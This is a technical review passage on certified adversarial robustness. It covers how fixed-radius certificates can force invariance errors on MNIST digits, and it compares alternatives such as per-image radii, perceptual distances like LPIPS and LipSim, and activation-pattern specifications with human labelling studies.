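Tramèr and colleagues also tested six networks without certificates, using only the digits whose label had changed. The six were an undefended ResNet-18, two adversarially trained networks, ABS, Binary-ABS and L0 Sparse. ABS compares the image with generative models of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. L0 Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform. In the table, the "ordinary attack" columns give accuracy against the original label, and the "changed digits" columns give agreement with people.

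| Network | L0, ordinary attack | L0, changed digits | L-infinity 0.3, ordinary attack | L-infinity 0.3, changed digits | L-infinity 0.4, ordinary attack | L-infinity 0.4, changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 radius 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
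| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |

The undefended network matched human labels most often in all three tests. At L-infinity 0.3, the two networks that best resisted ordinary attacks misclassified every changed digit. But ABS, which has no measured robustness at 0.4, still matched human labels on only 18% of the changed digits, so excessive invariance can't explain all the errors. Some of these digits are faint or oddly drawn, and a network trained on clean MNIST images may misclassify them for that reason alone.

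The comparison also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In the 2019 version, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the changed L0 digits, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the L-infinity network (56%). The 2020 version has the same figures for those two networks, but its baseline, an undefended ResNet-18, scored 80%.

A more controlled experiment supports the main claim. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same architecture, varying only the radius of the adversarial training from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with a larger radius matched human labels less often on the changed digits. A second series, trained against L1 attacks and tested on the L0 digits, showed the same pattern.

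A network trained at radius 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, so it gained almost no robustness beyond its own radius. Yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits redrawn at 0.3 and 0.4. Training at a smaller radius therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trace it to features in MNIST that still predict the label after large changes to the image but don't match what people look at.

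### Objections to the experiment

A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it covers 40% of the full brightness range and allows clearly perceptible changes, but defenses had been evaluated at that radius before the critics used it. Zhang and colleagues were competing with an earlier certified result at 0.4, and Binary-ABS had reported 60% accuracy there. At 0.3, a more common choice for MNIST, people saw a new digit in 26% of the handmade images. Zhang and colleagues certified up to 93% of test images at that radius, so if the handmade set is representative, the classifier would have to misclassify an image near at least 19% of them. The study included no redrawn digits at 0.1, the radius of the certified networks that Song and colleagues attacked, so it provides no evidence of changed labels there.

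The samples are small, so 44 successes out of 50 for the handmade attack at 0.4 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Even at 76%, more than 60% of test images would have a guaranteed error nearby. The uncertainty matters more at 0.3, where 13 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 40%.

Having one author draw the handmade digits is less of a problem. That author knew the purpose of the study, but the 40 labellers decided whether the digit had changed, and a better artist could only have found more changed digits. The images themselves leave more room for doubt, since a 70% majority means that up to three in ten labellers saw something else. A sensible classifier might lower its confidence or abstain on a faint 8 drawn over a 3, but the study scores only the label.

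The most serious objection is that all the images come from MNIST. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because its pixels are nearly black and white and its classes are well separated. They chose it, as did Tramèr and colleagues, because no other image dataset had networks with strong robustness at large radii. The property that makes robustness at 0.4 possible also makes the failure easy to produce, so the percentages can't be applied to photographs.

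In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same side effect in language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used a certified training method that makes a model ignore synonym swaps. For RoBERTa, this reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10%. But when an attacker replaced a word with its opposite, the model kept its old answer 67% of the time, up from 56%. They assumed that most of these replacements change the correct answer, and they built the list of opposites separately from the synonyms that the training covers. The result therefore shows that invariance can spread beyond the intended changes, which is a weaker finding than an error inside a certified set.

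Neural networks that classify the points of a graph, such as the members of a social network, allow a cleaner test. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate a point's most likely class after every change to its connections, without human labellers. Every network they tested kept predicting the original class after the correct class had changed, and this accounted for a considerable part of what researchers normally measure as robustness. Many points have only a few connections, so an attacker who can change a handful may replace all of them.

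In November 2026, *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* added a case where the correct answer can be computed exactly. The networks responded to 97.6% of the edits that changed the answer after ordinary training, but to only 66.0% to 79.0% after training to ignore irrelevant edits. A test using another kind of answer-changing edit would have suggested that this training did no harm.

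### A faster search on photographs

The search of Tramèr and colleagues takes minutes per image and works only where comparing pixels makes sense. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster method that works on ImageNet. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves in small steps towards a target image, such as a dog. It removes the part of each step that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like the dog, but the network still classifies it as a goose.

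This method does not limit how far an image can move from the source, and its final images are far from the source, so they do not contradict any certificate around the source. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance between the final image and the target photograph was only 0.046. Such an image is also an ordinary sensitivity adversarial example of the dog, as expected from the 2018 definition.

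The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended each source image with pairs of final images and measured the average confidence in the source class. Adversarial training at radius 4/255 raised that average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer.

### Training against both kinds of error

Training on more varied digits, so that the network can't rely on peculiarities of MNIST, only partly solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit and then changes its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits. They were also harder to make robust at large radii, which makes sense because a rotated and shifted 3 may lie close to an 8, and no network can give both answers. Those trained for large radii still did worse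 than an undefended network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added redrawn digits to the training images. They produced 500 with the automated search, had ten people label them, and tested the trained classifiers on 100 handmade digits from the 2020 study.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Redrawn digits |
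|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image together gave the best compromise, but it did worse than ordinary training on redrawn digits and worse than adversarial training on ordinary attacks. The gain from 57.9% to 71.0% is uncertain because the test set had only 100 digits. The human labels were essential, since accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% when Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network on the labels that the search algorithm assigns.

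Chen and colleagues reached a similar compromise for language models. Their training pulls a sentence's internal representation towards versions with synonyms and pushes it away from versions with opposites. For RoBERTa, the success rate of attacks with opposites fell from 56% with ordinary training to 33%. Synonym attacks succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 31% for ordinary training and 10% for certified training, so the method lost most of the protection that certified training gives against them.

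The trade-off may be avoidable. Gosch and colleagues proved that, for a new point added to a graph, a classifier exists that has the best possible accuracy and makes neither kind of error. In their experiments, giving the network the known labels of neighbouring points, which an image classifier doesn't have, greatly reduced its excessive invariance without hurting accuracy or ordinary robustness.

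For colour photographs, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to treat the two kinds of change differently during training. At an L-infinity radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, some attacked images begin to resemble another class, and forcing the network to keep the old label is costly. Standard adversarial training at this radius gave 64.9% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 81.1% at 8/255. Their method trains normally up to three-quarters of the full radius and then alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

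- For changes that probably preserve the label, the network has to keep its original prediction. The attack finds them by penalising visual difference, as measured by a separate network.
- For changes that may alter the label, the target is a blend of the network's prediction for the original and its prediction for a still more strongly attacked image. The network can therefore move part of the way towards the new class.

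Addepalli and colleagues report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. But the second kind of training uses the network's own prediction in place of human judgement. Because labelling attacked images is expensive, they tested the network with attacks that usually don't change the true label, and did not measure how often it agreed with people on images whose true label had changed. Their method, like that of Rauter and colleagues, has no certificate.

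## Why a fixed distance does not track the true label

At an L-infinity radius of 0.4, the certified ball around most MNIST digits contains images that people read as a different digit. A smaller radius would exclude those images but leave more harmless changes without a guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius solves both problems, because images that are close in a norm may have different true labels, and images with the same label may be far apart.

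### One ball and two kinds of error

For an image x with true label y, they define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Here O is again the label people assign, and excluding ⊥ means that blanking out the picture doesn't count as changing its label. In the toy task, the picture (0.6, 0.2) has ε* = 0.05 in the L-infinity norm, because dimming the first pixel to 0.55 changes the label to B.

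A distance is aligned with the true label if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. In symbols, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x). The L-infinity norm does not meet this condition at (0.6, 0.2). The swapped image (0.2, 0.6) has the same label but is 0.4 away, while (0.55, 0.2) has a different label and is 0.05 away.

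Where a distance fails the test, some image x₁ with the same label as x is at least as far away as x₂, the nearest image with a different label. There are then two cases:

- If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₁. The certificate allows the classifier to mislabel x₁, which would be a sensitivity adversarial example.
- If the radius is ε*(x) or larger, the ball includes x₂. The certificate forces the classifier to give x₂ the same label as x, which makes x₂ an invariance adversarial example.

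The error is certain in the second case but only possible in the first. Suppose a picture has a single pixel and counts as light if its brightness is above 0.5. A picture with brightness 0.6 is 0.1 away from the nearest dark picture but 0.4 away from the light picture with brightness 1.0, so the distance is misaligned with the label. Yet a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes. A ball around 0.6 that contains no dark picture is too small to reach 1.0, but the ball around 1.0 can be larger. The argument therefore limits what a single ball can guarantee, but does not settle whether a classifier can avoid both errors.

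### A perfect distance is as hard as perfect classification

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof works in both directions:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They take one example image from each class and give every new image the label of its closest example. By the definition of alignment, a new picture of a 3 is closer to the example of a 3 than to the other nine examples, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is always right.
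2. Suppose someone has a perfect classifier f. They define the distance between two images as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

The lemma rules out an easy route to a perfect distance, but it doesn't rule out a distance better than the L-infinity norm. A distance misaligned at one image in a million would fail the definition, just as the L-infinity norm does. The definition is also stricter than a certificate needs, because it requires every 4, however oddly written, to be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. A useful certificate only has to cover the changes an attacker is likely to make and exclude those that alter the label.

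The lemma supports Mangal and colleagues' doubts about a precise definition of similarity, but it does not justify keeping norms if another distance comes closer to human judgement. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the norm-ball threat model is both too weak and too strong, since real attackers can make larger changes but often cannot control every pixel.

### Robust features that do not define the label

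A classifier that ignores real differences between digits might be expected to do badly on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial two-class task to explain why it can do well. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has three kinds of features:

- x₁ equals z/2, and its sign defines the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
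- Each of d further features follows a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k, so it gives only a faint hint of the label.

The number k represents how varied the data are. With k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the label. But people who build a dataset usually clean it, for example by centring and straightening the digits, and unusual images drop out. The model represents this cleaning by reducing k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time.

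An attacker who changes x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse its sign and, with it, the true label. Reversing x₂ takes a change of 1. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂.

| Test | Uses only x₁ | Uses only x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cleaned data | 100% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy under attack at radius 0.49, original labels | 100% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy under attack at radius 0.99, original labels | 0% | 95.5% |
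| Accuracy under attack at radius 0.99, true labels | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on varied data (k = 100) | 100% | 50.5% |

The classifier that uses x₁ is always right, but at radius 0.99 the usual measure of robustness gives it a score of zero. That measure counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the original label, even after the attacker has changed the true label. Anyone who used it to train or select a classifier would therefore choose the one that uses x₂ at radius 0.99, but the one that uses x₁ at any radius below 0.5.

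These figures leave out a small share of wrong labels that Tramèr and colleagues add to the cleaned data. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the classifier that uses x₂ scores 94.5%, slightly below the paper's stated minimum of 1 − α/2, or 95%.

The paper also uses the model to explain ordinary adversarial examples, but its argument does not follow from the definitions. It claims that the most accurate classifier on cleaned data would rely partly on the faint features, so changes of roughly 1/√d to each could fool it. In fact, once x₁ is known, the other features add no information about the label, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone. The model therefore does not explain why ordinary training produces fragile classifiers, though it does explain how an over-robust one can score well.

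In a similar artificial task, Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit faint features and do not change the true label, while attacks on a robust classifier change features strongly tied to the label. When a robust network changes its answer under attack, the new answer may therefore be correct.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a real counterpart to x₂: the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since people write with thick and thin pens. In MNIST, however, it predicts the 8s fairly well, and because nearly all pixels are close to black or white, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects the count.

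A network can fit its training data at a given radius only if training images with different labels are at least twice that radius apart, since otherwise their balls would overlap. MNIST mostly meets this condition even at a radius of 0.4. It contains no 3 with a faint extra stroke that turns it into an 8, and Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large dataset collected in the same way might not contain one. Adding more test images of the same kind might therefore not reveal errors on such altered images. Certified accuracy cannot reveal them either, because it gives every image in a ball the label of the image at the centre.

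Data augmentation may be a remedy. In the model, randomizing x₂ and the faint features in the training data would force a classifier to rely on x₁. This only works if the designers already know which features are irrelevant. For digits, they know that small rotations and shifts are irrelevant, and training on such movements partly helped on the redrawn digits. At radii of 0.25 and above, Tramèr and colleagues could train these networks only by starting at 0.2 and raising the radius in small steps.

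### Smaller radii

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller radius. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend choosing the radius carefully, and a certificate with any radius below ε*(x) cannot force an error. In the artificial task, a radius below 0.5 eliminates the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues report that on MNIST, even networks trained for robustness at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended networks. The test images had been changed by 0.3 or 0.4, far more than those radii, so a certificate at the training radius would not have required these errors. A small radius keeps the proof consistent with the true label, but the training can still make a network ignore larger changes that alter the label.

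Tramèr and colleagues also cite a result that pairs of images with different true labels and nearly identical scores for every class are hard to find in robust networks but common in ordinary ones. They consider the two findings compatible, despite the apparent conflict, because a network's scores can change a lot without changing which class scores highest.

### A separate radius for each image

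A single radius for a whole dataset has to suit images that differ widely in how close they are to another class. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, study when a fixed radius is harmless. If at most 1% of inputs lie within distance r of the most accurate classifier's decision boundary, then the most robust classifier at radius r is at most one percentage point less accurate than the most accurate one.

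A slight increase in the radius can make the most robust classifier much less accurate. Suppose half of all inputs are a one-pixel picture with value 0.4, from class A, and half are a one-pixel picture with value 0.6, from class B. At any radius below 0.1, a classifier with a threshold at 0.5 is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. At radius 0.11, the balls around the two pictures overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. The threshold classifier is now robust at neither. A classifier that always answers A is robust at one, which is the best possible, although it mislabels half the inputs. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the most accurate and the most robust classifier can differ on half the data in this way.

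A fixed radius can also be too small. In another of their examples, one pair of inputs from opposite classes is 0.2 apart and a second pair is 1.1 apart. The first pair limits the radius to 0.1. A classifier can satisfy that radius with a boundary only 0.1 from one input of the second pair, although a boundary midway between them would be 0.55 from each.

To solve this, they give each training image a radius of c·ρ, where ρ is its distance to the nearest training image of another class and c is at most 1/2, so balls from different classes never overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still becomes as accurate as desired, given enough data and deterministic labels. The amount of data in the theorem is impractical, because it grows at least as fast as 3 to the power of the number of pixels. For MNIST, that factor alone has 375 digits.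 Their experiments used small artificial datasets.

The larger problem is that ρ depends on which images the dataset contains. If the closest picture of class B to (0.6, 0.2) is (0.5, 0.1), the rule with c = 1/2 gives a radius of 0.05, which equals ε*. If the closest one is (0.2, 0.2), the radius is 0.2, and the ball contains many pictures of class B. On MNIST, two different digits usually differ by almost 1 at some pixel, so the rule would set radii close to 0.5, which is larger than the 0.4 at which people saw new digits in most of the handmade images.

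Other methods set the radius during adversarial training. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) finds that on CIFAR-10 a radius of 8/255 is too large for some images and too small for others, and reports that separate radii improve the balance between accuracy and robustness. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), this method adjusts each radius by checking whether an attack succeeds, while a similar method, MMA, uses the smallest change that fools the network. Networks trained with MMA were no more robust under strong attacks than those trained with standard adversarial training. Both methods measure the distance to the network's decision boundary instead of ε*(x). If a network already ignores a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, no attack succeeds there, so the radius can grow past the point where the true label changes.

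### Certificates in a perceptual distance

Researchers can replace the norm with a distance that better matches what people see, instead of adjusting the radius. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently, and approximates it with a neural network. This approximation, called LPIPS, feeds two images through the same trained network and compares the values inside it. At each layer and position, it scales these values to unit length, so that the distance depends on their pattern and not their strength. LPIPS is then the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

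In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) published what they believe were the first certificates in LPIPS distance. Their classifier stores a set of learned prototypes for each class and gives an image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest correct prototype is 0.3 away and the nearest wrong one is 0.7 away, the certified radius is at least (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Moving the image by less than 0.2 adds less than 0.2 to the first distance and takes less than 0.2 from the second, so the correct prototype stays nearest. They also derived tighter bounds for LPIPS by using the fact that the scaled values have a fixed length and are never negative.

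On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly classified 80.3% of unaltered images and was certified on 40.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had scored 71.6% on unaltered images and 9.8% under attacks within the same distance. More than four years later, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still cites this comparison.

But the new classifier had almost no resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 23% under L-infinity attacks of size 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Under L2 attacks of size 0.25, its accuracy was 29%, whereas smoothing methods certify over 70% at that radius. The LPIPS network is itself vulnerable to adversarial changes, so a change that people cannot see may produce a large LPIPS distance and put the image outside the certified ball. LPIPS distance therefore also fails to track the true label, and it misses some of the changes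 that norm balls cover.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an attacker can manipulate a perceptual distance. They used a dataset in which people had judged which of two pictures was more similar to a third. DreamSim, then the leading perceptual distance, agreed with people 96.2% of the time on unaltered pictures. The table shows how often DreamSim and LipSim, the paper's new distance, agreed with people after L2 attacks on the third picture.

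| L2 size of the attack | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

LipSim is a distance computed by a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained to imitate DreamSim. Changing a picture by an L2 distance of δ changes its LipSim distance to any other picture by at most δ, which gives a certificate for each comparison. For the version in the table, the share of comparisons certified to agree with people was 62.9% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 11.2% at 108/255, far below its results under attack.

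LipSim's certificates cover the distance measure rather than a classifier, and they are again defined over an L2 ball. The Lipschitz bound also limits how well the distance can track the true label, because a small L2 change that alters the label must still produce a small LipSim distance. Judging which of two images looks more similar to a reference is also a different task from deciding whether an image still belongs to its class.

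Brau and colleagues note that Lipschitz certificates do not require an Lp norm, and describe a text classifier whose certified radius is a number of edits. Such distances have the same weakness, since a single edit can reverse a text's meaning by inserting the word "not". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a test that takes one list of edits that preserve a text's meaning and one of edits that change it, then subtracts the largest squared distance in the first list from the smallest in the second. If the result is positive, every listed edit that changes the meaning is farther from the original text than every listed edit that preserves it. The same test would work for images, with small rotations in one list and redrawn digits in the other. It covers only the listed changes, but it is practical, unlike a perfect distance.

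### Activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, propose giving up distances from known images. They found that even the two most similar MNIST images of the same digit are much farther apart in the L-infinity norm than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of that radius around the training images therefore contain none of the test images.

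They instead describe a class by what happens inside the network. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive. Their method works as follows:

1. Run all training images of a digit through the network.
2. List the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these images, and those that are inactive for at least 99%. The two lists form the digit's activation pattern.
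3. Use a verifier to prove that the network gives the correct label to every possible input that follows the pattern.

For the digit 1, the proof succeeded without any limit on the distance from a known image, and 84% of the 1s in the test set followed the pattern. For the other digits, 71% to 82% of test images did. A stricter pattern is easier to verify but covers fewer images. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% adds neurons to the pattern, and only 40% of the 1s then follow it.

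The coverage figures make the published proofs look more complete than they are. Near one image of a 9, the verifier found an input that followed the pattern for 9 but the network classified as a 4. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues combined patterns with L-infinity balls and proved robustness at radius 0.12 for three of seven images, each against only one wrong class. They did not report how many CIFAR-10 test images followed the patterns.

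A more basic objection is that the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check. Suppose a network for the artificial task uses only x₂ and has one neuron that is active when x₂ is positive. In the cleaned data, that neuron is active for 95.5% of the inputs whose true label is +1, so a threshold of 95% would include it in the pattern. The verifier would then prove that every input with this pattern receives the label +1. But these inputs include all those on which an attacker has reversed x₁, whose true label is −1. The proof shows that the network is consistent with itself, so an over-robust network would pass this check.

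People cannot easily check a pattern either, because a list of active neurons means little to them. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts such patterns with its own specifications for computer systems. These specifications apply to more than one network, and experts can compare them with their knowledge of the task.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that verification needs a precise definition of a class, but people use machine learning because they cannot write one down. The researchers make neuron activation patterns more general by removing neurons from them one at a time and keeping each removal if the proof still succeeds. In one example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, balls around three reference points covered 4.2% of the region where the correct advice was a weak left turn. A pattern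 learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and removing neurons raised this to 32.4%.

They suggest that a pattern covering all the data from a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. To match the true label, the pattern would also have to exclude every image of other classes, and finding such patterns for all classes would again mean solving the classification task. The method is also limited to small networks for now. The 2024 paper estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but verifying them was still impractical.

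## Label changes inside the balls used for natural images

On MNIST, an L-infinity change of 0.4 can turn most digits into other digits. Researchers usually certify much smaller radii on photographs, up to 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity and 1.0 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and up to 3.0 in L2 on ImageNet. One small study found label changes within the 8/255 L-infinity ball for about 3% of CIFAR-10 test images. Other studies report label changes only for larger perturbations, and none of them tested whether a certified network makes a forced error on a photograph.

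### The first four examples

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on digits, but they expected the same failure on photographs once networks became robust at larger radii. They supported this with one demonstration of their own and three examples from other papers.

In one demonstration, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph took a change of L2 size 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry in another took 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. The true label clearly changes in both photographs, but both modifications are more than six times the largest radius at which papers usually report certified accuracy on ImageNet.

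They also cite a picture of a cat that comes to look like a shower curtain after an L-infinity change of 16/255. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018), the source of the picture, covers photographs with patterns that graphics software uses to imitate natural textures. It presents the picture as an ordinary adversarial example, a cat that a classifier mislabels, and limits the size of the change to preserve the true label. Co and colleagues did not ask people what the picture showed. The classifier's prediction was also uncertain, with a probability of 23.6% for "shower curtain" and a total of 35.4% for the three leading cat classes, so the picture is weak evidence of a label change. The change is also about eight times the L-infinity radius of 2/255 that an L2 certificate of 3.0 guarantees on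 ImageNet.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested how people label altered images. For each norm, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and made two altered versions of each, both designed to fool the adversarially trained Madry network. One version stayed structurally similar to the original, by a standard measure of visual similarity, and the other was less similar. Separate groups of people then named the object in the unaltered images or in one of the altered versions.

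| Size of the change | Unaltered images | Similar structure | Less similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

Two changes of the same size can therefore have very different effects on people. People may also answer wrongly because a picture is unclear, rather than because they see a different object. On CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 0.1, average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, so many people were probably guessing. In the paper's MNIST study, people named the original digit only 3% of the time after a researcher had redrawn about 4.5% of the pixels, yet their confidence stayed at 4.19. The CIFAR-10 results show that changes of the sizes tested can hide the true label, but not how often they create a new one. Those sizes are about three times the L-infinity radius of 8/255 and six times the L2 radius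 of 1.0.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 and then attacked it with changes of up to 32/255. The attacked images often looked like members of another class, and blending them with the originals gave a smooth sequence from one class to the other. Attacks on an ordinary network produced only noisy copies of the original, which matches what Addepalli and colleagues found in their artificial task.

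Tsipras and colleagues used L2 attacks of size 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. They judged the images themselves and ran no labelling study. They say that changes this large can alter the true class, which would make training against them impossible. Two other groups nevertheless tried to make CIFAR-10 networks robust at 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that those networks are already too invariant.

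### Attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255

The best evidence at a radius that researchers certify comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained a large network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. They then examined the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified.

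Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 chose a class for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too. On average, they chose the original class for about 64% of the attacked images, 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, about 280 "deceptive" images, the network and most labellers chose the same new class. The rest showed no clear object. Only the deceptive images, 2.8% of the test set, meet the definition of a label change used for the digits, which excludes unreadable images.

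The true share could be lower or higher. There were few labellers, and they knew the purpose of the study. Some images were also hard to classify even without an attack, as the network misclassified about 630 unaltered test images. But the attack was designed to fool the network, not people, so a search for changes that mislead people might find more. The labellers also never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and the true label may have changed in some of those.

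This network changed its answer along with the people, so the deceptive images are not invariance adversarial examples for it. Its new answer matched the true label, but the benchmark counted it as an error. A network with a certificate of radius 8/255 for the unaltered image would fail on the deceptive version, because it would have to keep the old label.

The published numbers do not establish that any network has such a certificate. On MNIST, most test images had certificates and most could be changed into another digit, so the two groups had to overlap. On CIFAR-10, the known label changes at 8/255 affect 2.8% of test images, and the networks that the Shadow Attack spoofed certified fewer than 30% at this radius, so the two groups could have no overlap. They probably overlap little, since images close to another class are harder to certify. Computing certificates for the unaltered versions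 of the 280 images would show whether a particular network certifies any of them at this radius.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that adversarial training would level off near 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255, even with unlimited resources. They based this on curves fitted to results from networks of many sizes, trained on varying amounts of generated data. People would score about 90.5% on the attacked test set if they labelled all 7,371 remaining images correctly. The match suggests that label changes and unreadable images account for much of the error left at that limit, though it depends on that generous assumption and on only three people.

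### Photographs at ImageNet resolution

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to find small image changes that alter what people see. They altered ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by attacking a network adversarially trained at L2 radius 3.0. They then showed the altered photographs, for a fifth of a second each, to 119 people recruited online, who chose among nine kinds of animal.

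When the images were changed by an L2 distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected from guessing. A distance of 30 is fairly small, since two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of the same size left people's answers stable, and attacks on an ordinary network had little effect. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

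The smallest change for which more than 10% of answers named the chosen animal had an L2 size of about 9, three times the certified radius of 3.0. Even at that size, most answers did not name the chosen animal. The percentages are averages over answers, so they do not show how many photographs had a majority for a new class. Participants could not answer that a picture was unclear.

Changes to an image generally had to be about twice as large for people to switch answers as often as a second robust network did. At these sizes, the robust networks were still more sensitive than people. They would show the opposite problem, excessive invariance, only if they kept their answers under changes that altered people's.

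### A ceiling from overlap between classes

If images of different classes lie close together, no classifier can be both correct and robust on all of them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates that this limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The best certified result it lists is 62.84%, from 2023.

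The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a task. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Requiring robustness adds a further loss. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with brightnesses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the label is A below 0.5 and B above it. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors. At a certified radius of 0.1, however, every input between 0.4 and 0.6 has an input of the other class in its ball, and no classifier can be robustly correct on more than 80% of inputs.

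For real images, the calculation works as follows:

1. Estimate how the images of each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known image and adds up the bumps.
2. Spread each image's label evenly over its ball. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels conflict.
3. Give each point the label with the most weight, and find the boundaries between the resulting regions.
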